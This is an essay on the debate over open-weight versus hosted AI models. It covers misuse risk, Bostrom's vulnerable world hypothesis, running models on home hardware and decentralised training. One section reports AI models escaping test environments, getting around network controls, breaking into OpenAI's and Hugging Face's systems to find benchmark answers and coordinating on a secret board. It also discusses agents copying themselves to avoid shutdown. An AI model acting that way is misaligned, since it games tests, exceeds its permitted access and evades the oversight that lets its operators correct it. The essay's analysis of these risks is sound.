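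Private chat also doesn't protect people who never agreed to let an AI read their messages. A friend who sends Buterin a message on Signal expects him to read it, but probably doesn't expect a model to. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make a related argument in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They argue that secure messengers are meant to keep a conversation private to the people in it, and that better hardware does not fully reconcile this with having an AI process the messages.

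### What a provider can no longer see

Companies that run AI models look for misuse partly by examining what their customers write. Marlinspike thinks this is dangerous in itself and says that AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026). He has a point, because a system that searches every conversation for bomb plots needs only a new list of words to search for protest plans.

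A provider that can't read conversations still has some safeguards. The model keeps its trained refusals, which customers can't remove, and an automatic filter can run inside the sealed area and block a request without showing it to anyone. But the provider loses every safeguard that depends on a person reading conversations. Its staff can't discover a new kind of fraud by reading suspicious chats, or notice that five harmless-looking questions from five accounts add up to one dangerous project. After an attack, they have no records to give to investigators. The filter will also tend to get worse as criminals learn to avoid it, because nobody can check it against real conversations.

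Buterin's payment scheme partly addresses abuse by anonymous customers. It includes a financial penalty for abusive requests, and a model that both sides have agreed on in advance could decide what counts as abuse. The penalty would probably discourage spammers, but it would hardly deter someone planning a massacre, and the company would still not know who that person was.

Even so, the operator of a private service can still repair or recall its model, as with any hosted one.

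## The safety case against releasing uncontrolled models

The safety case against releasing uncontrolled models starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but it applies only to some models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-source software has done more good than harm, and thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin. They expected some later models to reach it, and argued that developers should not publish those, at least at first. By extreme risks they meant serious physical harm or the breakdown of essential services, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

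### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can publish a private model later but can't take back a published one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since some work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. The others work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization.

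If a developer isn't sure whether a model is dangerous, waiting deprives the public of some months of use, while releasing it too soon may do irreversible harm. This is a good reason for caution, but not for waiting forever, because testers never learn everything about a model. Delay also matters to the people a model could help, such as the speakers of languages neglected by large companies whom Tse and colleagues mention. They also cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

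A developer also learns less from pre-release tests of a model it publishes than of one it hosts. Customers of a hosted model get roughly what the developer tested, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and train the model in a dangerous skill it lacked during the tests. Seger and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to cover what people might turn a model into. A careful developer would have to remove the refusals itself before release, train the model on dangerous material and test what it can then do, though outsiders would still have years to find a better method.

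Criminals who find a model's flaw useful have good reason to ignore a corrected version. Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect, so a company that only wanted to improve its customer-service bot might make it less safe.

The developer can't see any of this happening or trace an attack to a particular copy. Labels that mark text or pictures as machine-made don't help much, because the owner of a model can remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation, on the grounds that prevention alone won't be enough.

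### One in a million

Most people who download a model will never hurt anyone with it. Critics reply that most is not enough. Suppose a million people have a copy, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it. Any given person refrains with probability 0.999999. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore about 63 per cent. For N people who each misuse the model with probability p, it is

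1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of at least one misuse depends almost entirely on N times p, the expected number of misusers. That chance rises to 99.995 per cent with ten million holders and is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand. To bring the risk from a million holders down to 1 per cent, each holder would have to be about a hundred times less likely to misuse the model.

The total risk grows over time because released models cannot be recalled. If the chance is one in a million per person per year, a million people who keep their copies for ten years create as much total risk as ten million people who keep theirs for one year. A company could withdraw a hosted model after the first bad year.

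These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows p for any serious attack. The formula also leaves out how much harm each misuse does, so the 63 per cent is frightening only if a single misuse could be a catastrophe. By the same formula, somebody in a large country will almost certainly misuse a kitchen knife this week, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should ban them.

Most attempts at catastrophe would also fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 63 per cent falls to about 1 per cent. Defenders can reduce it further with vaccines or software updates, and halving the attackers' chance of success roughly halves the risk. Some attackers would have succeeded anyway, with a textbook, a search engine or another model. If the same people would have had a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a disaster without this model, publishing it adds only 0.2 percentage points. The decision to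 publish should depend on this added risk, called the marginal risk.

N is also smaller than the number of downloads. Tse and colleagues point out that running and altering the largest published models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so misuse of those models will mostly come from well-resourced groups. That is only partly comforting, because such groups are also more likely to succeed.

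People don't make these choices independently, either, because they copy one another. For the same average p, copying makes it more likely that there will be no misuse at all, but also that one attack will lead to several.

The same arithmetic applies to developers. Suppose ten companies each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65 per cent. The companies that hold back can't undo the release, and neither can the public in countries that would have voted against it. One company can therefore decide for everyone, and it tends to be the one most optimistic about its model's safety.

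### Bostrom's urn

Whether a single misuse could be catastrophic depends on what the technology makes possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

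Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicists who discovered nuclear fission could not have known that in advance. Bostrom thinks that if bombs had been easy to make, extortionists, fanatics, people with delusions and people curious to see the result would have destroyed many cities. His reasoning, as in the sum above, is that among enough people, somebody will do almost anything.

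The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent secret crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

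Bostrom also explains that the danger of a weapon depends on both how easy it is to make and how much harm it can do. If five people with moderate skills could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, one success would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. This is why critics of open models worry so much about biology. A model that helps thousands of people commit fraud does a lot of damage, but societies can absorb it and respond.

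He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One of his suggestions for reducing the danger from biology is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This closely resembles the choice between hosted and personal models.

General protection against black balls would require much more. Everyone in the world would have to be under constant surveillance, and in some cases governments would need to have it in place before the invention arrived. To a cypherpunk, this looks like a good reason to reject the whole argument, because such surveillance is the tyranny that people wanted personal models to prevent.

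Critics can reply that if a model really were a black ball, controlling the few companies able to train it would intrude on far fewer people than watching a million owners after its release. Someone who dislikes surveillance therefore has a reason to prefer early controls on developers. But those controls work only while training a dangerous model remains too expensive for everyone else, and a government might well impose both the controls and the surveillance.

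### When the owner loses control too

So far the danger has come from what people intend to do with a model, but a model free of outside control may also escape its owner's control. Summer Yue's agent only deleted some email, but a more capable agent might obtain money or computers without permission, evade monitoring, or copy itself to another machine. Seger and colleagues list these abilities among the dangers but admit that they are more speculative than the rest.

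Publishing the weights could make an agent harder to shut down. An agent that depends on a hosted model may copy its instructions to a second computer, but it still needs the company's servers for every step, and the company can close the account. An agent that runs on a published model can download the weights and run them on a rented machine, which keeps working if the owner unplugs the first computer. The owner may also have weakened the model's good behavior while removing its refusals.

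The loss-of-control argument is about what could happen. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than it is for closed models, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Evidence may be lacking partly because published models have been less capable than the best closed ones. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Kimi K3, a published Chinese model, broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. This case shows that published models can misbehave in this way, but not that publication was to blame.

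In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander gives another reason not to single out open models. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably share human aims, so hobbyists are not undoing a solution that the big companies have found. If the companies do find one, he argues, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones, which will give everyone time to prepare and give defenders the stronger AI. His argument weakens as that gap narrows. Mozilla put the gap at just over four months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

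### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known escape of 2026 involved a model that nobody outside OpenAI could download. In July, the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and was running them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

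OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym, and as far as anyone can tell, they did not intend to harm the company. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. They had coordinated the attack on a secret message board. Over the preceding weeks, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

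Critics of open models can say they had described this danger. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI has security staff and records of what its models do, and it still failed to notice in time, so a person running a similar agent at home would have had little chance of noticing. Uncensored models also run with reduced safeguards, as these agents did. OpenAI could at least decide afterwards who would have access to the model.

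Supporters of open models draw the opposite lesson, that closed laboratories can't be trusted to keep models safe. The letter Microsoft organised, dated three days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, doesn't mention the incident but argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories add that a failure at any one company matters more if a few companies hold all the strongest models.

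The incident is strong evidence against trusting a company just because it keeps its weights secret. But it does little to justify publishing them, since the same model on thousands of computers could have gone wrong thousands of times. It best supports letting outsiders examine closed laboratories. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page analysis without anyone publishing the model. However, Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which is a weakness of inspections that depend on a company's invitation.

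### Anthropic's position and Techdirt's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting to ban its competition. Dario Amodei answered in July 2026 that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

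Anthropic supports three other measures. It wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It also wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. Amodei says the tests should show whether open models carry a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. China would have to take part, and he thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten it too.

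Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory testing. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous for a similar reason: Amodei praises open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If every strong open model then failed the test, and nobody could publish a model that failed, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on strong open models.

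Mike Masnick criticized the statement two days later on the technology-policy blog Techdirt (2026). He thinks Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. His best point is that punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it.

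That is a good reply on misuse, but Amodei mainly wants to stop distillation because he fears that an authoritarian state will catch up with the American frontier. A safety test before release wouldn't prevent that, because the state could keep its best model for the army. Amodei acknowledges that many of the companies he wants to keep from distilling also release open models. A crackdown would probably mean fewer good open models, and he doesn't consider that drawback.

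Masnick also shares Artem X's worry that only the largest companies could afford to comply. The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this, but it wouldn't help a small company or a group of volunteers that wanted to publish a strong model.

He accuses Anthropic of "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy, by presenting its products as so dangerous that the public needs the company's protection. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, told Tom's Hardware that American calls to slow down came at a very suspicious time, just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices, though she also believes the safety concerns are real. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say the extra scrutiny could let the largest companies shut out competitors.

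The suspicion is reasonable, but it cannot explain all of the concern. Z.AI publishes its models and still accepts that releases are irreversible. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Neither company gains from making open models look bad. They may have been responding to China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools for serious cyberattacks, so their decisions aren't independent evidence of danger. They do show that caution about open releases is no longer limited to American companies promoting their own products.

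### Defence, secrecy and waiting

The signatories of Microsoft's letter concede that nobody can control published weights, but they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models to find and fix weaknesses first. A hospital's security team can run an open model on its own network without anyone's permission, next to data that it isn't allowed to send to a company. When a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked for a reversal. The Next Web notes that Anthropic itself made the advocates' argument at the time, saying that other companies' models widely offered the capability that prompted the restriction.

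Masnick makes the "many eyes" argument as well. Seger and colleagues accept it for ordinary software but expect powerful models to favour attackers, partly because faults in a model are harder to fix. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. For example, he says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

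Both sides are probably right about different threats. Engineers can send a software update to millions of machines in a day or so, and a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Nobody can protect people's bodies against a biological threat that fast. A developer who takes the argument about defenders seriously might therefore publish a model that is good at computer security and leave dangerous biology out of its training.

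The advocates are also right that secrecy fails. In Bostrom's story, if America had banned nuclear physics to hide the easy bomb, students would have guessed the secret, employees would have leaked it, and scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its actual bomb, but it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Secrecy mostly delays discovery, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Seger and colleagues rely on this when they say that a model too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish once society is more resilient. In the meantime, they suggest releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access.

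Alexander also expects dangerous open models, but he wouldn't try to ban them yet. He thinks the public refuses to pay for protection against future disasters and then overreacts to the first real one, so he would save his political effort for threats that would come without warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plans. He expects criminals to cause small attacks before large ones, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that the government will panic after the first small attack and ban open models anyway.

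A ban after the first attack would not remove the models already on people's disks. Alexander's plan to wait therefore works only if models become dangerous gradually, so that the ones in circulation by then can help to kill a few people but not a whole town. He admits that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attempts at bioterrorism are so rare and AI is improving so fast, but he expects hacking to frighten people in time.

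## Whether individuals can have strong models of their own

Advocates and critics both tend to assume that ordinary people can have strong models on their own computers. That depends on whether having a model means running it or training it. Many people already run models on laptops. No individual can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but groups have begun to train smaller ones together over the internet.

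### Memory and speed

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. Since a byte has eight bits, the space they need is roughly

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. People who run a model at home usually download a version with the weights rounded to fewer bits, which makes the model much smaller but a little less accurate. Buterin's 35-billion-weight model takes up 70 GB at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 122 billion weights needs 61 GB, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, needs 1,400 GB.

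The rule's estimate is slightly low. Kimi K3's actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors for groups of weights, and developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The computer also needs some spare memory for the conversation. Buterin's model only just fits on a 24 GB graphics card, and he found that one popular program, ollama, could not fit it on the card, while another, llama-server, could.

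Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the fetching usually takes longer. If a laptop's memory delivered 250 GB a second and the processor had to read all 17.5 GB of weights for each token, it could write at most 14 tokens a second. A hosting company can generate more tokens with the same memory bandwidth because it can fetch some weights once and use them for many customers' conversations, while a person at home usually has only one conversation going.

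Many recent models divide much of their network into blocks called experts, and a small router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the hosted version of Buterin's model as "35B-A3B", meaning that about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights are active at once. At 4 bits each, those 3 billion weights take up 1.5 GB, so the imaginary laptop's limit rises from 14 tokens a second to about 167. This design reduces computation and bandwidth use, but all 35 billion weights still have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

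Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, plus some parts that are always active, for a total of 104 billion active weights. At 4 bits per weight, that is 52 GB per token, so the hypothetical laptop would write fewer than five tokens a second even if it had enough memory to hold the model. Artem X hopes to leave the weights on a solid-state disk and load only those used for each token. With a disk that delivers 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds to load, and a 200-word email would take more than twenty minutes. Keeping the always-active parts in memory would help, but the model would probably still be too slow for someone who needs a quick answer.

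### What a good laptop can do

Buterin tried two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on three machines for *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He measured these speeds, in tokens per second:

| Machine | 35 billion weights | 122 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 (24 GB) | 90 | does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro (128 GB) | 51 | 18 |
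| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine (128 GB) | 60 | 22 |

He finds anything slower than 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth using, and he considers 90 ideal. By that standard the larger model is useless to him on all three machines, because it either doesn't fit or runs too slowly. The DGX Spark particularly disappointed him, because its makers promote it as a desktop supercomputer but a good laptop beat it.

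He admits that these laptops are expensive, and suggests that people who can't afford one buy a machine with a group of friends and connect to it remotely. That would again be a hosted service, though a very small one run by friends.

The 35-billion-parameter model is fast, but its quality varies. Buterin found that it does extremely well on familiar tasks and breaks down quickly on others. It wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake correctly at the first attempt. But when he gave it a simple task involving the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back, it answered 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. The cryptographic problem was in Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum, and he tried writing the code by hand before finally sending the problem to Claude.

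One programmer thinks laptops can already handle transcription, summaries, translation and grammar, and that much weaker laptops and even phones can too. But he wouldn't leave his model alone to keep improving a program. This is one person's experience with one family of models, but it suggests that whether a personal model is strong enough depends on what someone wants it for. An activist can have a private translator now, but someone who hopes to match a large company's AI needs much more.

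### How far open models lag

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the most capable open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives an average of about three months for October 2025.

The four-month lag may understate how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months. A lag in months usually counts back to the first closed model that scored as high as the open model does now, so it leaves out any sudden jump since then. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb gives an example from a different index. In June 2026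 GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for in the same way, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that its data is imperfect and that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

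*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in hacking. Models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and also attacked simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

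Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests, so the gap had narrowed. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would make similar advances. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, after those tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

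Newer figures are at the upper end of the July range. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. A September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture gave a lag of about seven months. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't prove that the gap has widened again.

A gap of four to seven months is short by most standards, and it may not matter to someone whose task an open model can already do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

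### The best open model and the best one at home

Those lags apply to the best open models, and hardly anyone can run the largest ones at home. Thirteen DGX Sparks would have just enough memory to hold Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot's page lists a data-centre server as the hardware for it.

On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, the closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and Kimi K2.6, the large open model that preceded K3, scored 151.6. The hosted version of Buterin's laptop-sized model, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9, about 7 points behind Kimi K2.6 and more than 14 behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The larger gap is about a year's progress at the recent rate. These scores are rough, and the laptop-sized model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151. A version compressed to fit on a laptop might also do slightly worse than the hosted one.

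An earlier comparison, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, had a similar result. It found that a single gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months before. Epoch AI added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

A personal model that lags by a year can still be very capable. The original GPT-4, the leading model of spring 2023, scores only 126 on the same index. A person with an expensive laptop can now run a much better model than any company was selling three years ago. Progress in closed models doesn't make her model less capable, but it does change what she can expect from other people's software, including software used to attack her.

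The largest open models are getting harder to run. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model. Home users therefore depend less on the giant models than on how quickly developers can fit the same ability into smaller ones. Ahmad Osman, in a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), predicts that a single 32 GB gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. If he is right, that ability will have taken about a year and a half to move from a very large open model to a home computer, and closed models will have improved in the meantime.

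Someone who wants Kimi K3 sooner can rent it. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If one company cuts a customer off, she can switch to another that offers the same model, which she couldn't do with Claude if Anthropic switched it off everywhere. Renting therefore makes her less dependent on the developer, but it doesn't give her privacy, because whoever owns the server still handles her text.

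### Training over the internet

A person with one graphics card can fine-tune a small model but can't train one from scratch that competes with Alibaba's. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher.

Companies train models in data centres because the machines have to exchange so much data. In the simplest arrangement, each machine has a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and calculates how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. The machines then average their changes, update their copies and start the next step together.

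Home internet connections are much too slow to send every change to a large model's weights at each training step. For a model with 5 billion weights, the changes take up 20 GB if each is a 32-bit number. Sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, while a step in a data centre can take less than a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training software also waits for every machine. If one participant turns off her computer, the whole job stops, and the others have to go back to the last saved copy.

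Decentralised methods let machines train separately for many steps between exchanges. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then calculated how far each weight had moved. It sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. It carried most of the unsent remainder into the next round, so that small changes that kept going in the same direction would eventually be sent. Everyone then averaged the changes and continued from the same new model.

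This made each message more than 146 times smaller. At that rate, the 20 GB in the example shrinks to about 0.14 GB, which takes 11 seconds to send, and the participants send it once every 30 steps. But the copies drift apart while they are trained separately, so averaging them is less exact than averaging after every step.

Several groups have tried such methods on fairly large models. The table gives an estimate of the computation for each run, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues.

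| Run | Organiser | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | not tested there |

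Consilience scored no better than random guessing, though Lidin and colleagues tested a copy from its first run and describe its training as ongoing. Covenant-72B did slightly better on the exam than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, and slightly worse on some other tests. That is an achievement, since many engineers would have expected slow connections and unreliable strangers to ruin a model of that size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of the computation used for Kimi K2.5 and less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

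Lidin and colleagues expected each of its participants to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, which ruled out hobbyists with laptops. Anyone who had the processors could join without permission, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions, so that saboteurs and people who copied others' work would gain little. The participants exchanged files through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American company, and a strict cypherpunk might object to that dependence.

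Pluralis came closer to the idea of ordinary people pooling their computers. Avraham and colleagues trained the model for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards, and a few of their own. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The team split the model into seven stages. Each machine held only one stage and sent its results, heavily compressed, to the next. Relative to its computing power, the network trained 63 per cent as efficiently as a data centre, and the model's results were close to those of a conventionally trained model.

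At the speed of that run, the same machines would need about 25 years to match the computation Kimi K2.5 required. Finishing in 40 days would take about 74,000 of them, even if the method worked as well at that size. It probably wouldn't, because a much larger model needs more stages or machines with more memory. Enough gaming computers exist, but someone would have to persuade their owners to leave them on and pay for the electricity.

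Pluralis's solution to the funding problem would make the model less personal. No participant in its system ever has the complete weights, and Avraham and colleagues describe an extension meant to make extracting them impossible. The network could then charge for using the model and share the income among the people who trained it. They would own the model collectively, much as shareholders own a company, but none of them could download it, retrain it privately or run it without the network. This might suit someone who worries mainly about dependence on Google or OpenAI, but not Hartford, who wants his own computer to do what he wants.

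### Dependence on donated weights

For now, nearly every capable personal model starts with weights that a company has given away. Smaller organisations that know how to train models often build on these weights too. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models that fit on a gaming graphics card includes Nous Research's DeepHermes 3, a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral.

The companies that release models decide which ones to release and on what terms. Willison reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that host models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Alibaba publishes some Qwen models and keeps others on its servers. A company could also keep publishing enormous models but stop making small ones, which would leave people with laptops nothing new they could run.

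If every donor stopped releasing models, the ones already on people's disks would keep working as well as before. But if closed models went on gaining 14 points a year, a laptop model that was one year behind when the releases stopped would be two years behind a year later. Fine-tuning could teach it new habits and some new skills, but probably couldn't make up for all the missing progress.

Decentralised training would then matter much more than it does today. Covenant-72B shows that a group can already make a useful model without its own data centre, and better methods could reduce the computation the next one needs. Such a group would need more than computing power, though. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model's surprisingly good results is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and traces the company's line of models back to 2021. Volunteers would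 need comparable experience, good training data and money for many failed experiments. Until some group has all of these, a few companies will largely determine how strong a personal model can be, and will keep that power over the people who run one.

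## Whether spreading models spreads power

Artem X and George Hotz expect power over AI to spread if enough people have capable models. Some of the strongest critics of large technology companies share Hotz's dislike of the companies' dominance but doubt that power will spread this way. They think a company can release its model weights to everyone and remain about as powerful, because its power comes mainly from other things.

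### What a release leaves with the company

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this argument in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that outsiders can inspect an open model, reuse it and build on it. But a company needs much more than weights to make an AI system and earn money from it, and downloading a model doesn't provide the rest. The company needs data centres full of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. It needs a great deal of data, and people to label examples and rate answers, often for low pay. Its engineers need programming tools, and the main ones, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders build on those tools, the two companies can easily use the results and hire the people who did the work. A company also needs a way to reach customers, which Google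 has through its search engine and its phones.

Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies use the word "open" to influence lawmakers. A company that publishes weights can say that openness serves innovation and democracy and deserves lighter rules, while one that sells access to a closed model can say that openness is dangerous. Either may be sincere, but their dispute leaves lawmakers less time to ask who owns the data centres.

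Chatham House, a policy institute in London, takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI, and says that only decentralising access to the technology and its use can reduce that risk. One of its examples is BLOOM, an open language model comparable to GPT-3 that more than 1,000 researchers built together, though they trained it on a supercomputer that the French state had paid for. The disagreement is partly that Chatham House wants to spread the use of AI, while the *Nature* article is mostly about the means of making it.

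Download records offer some support to both sides. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. It measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each developer's share of downloads, so ten developers with a tenth each would score 0.1 and a monopolist would score 1. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of all downloads. The index then fell steeply. By 2025, companies' share had dropped from about 69 to 37 per cent, while unaffiliated individuals' share had risen from about 17 to 39 per cent.

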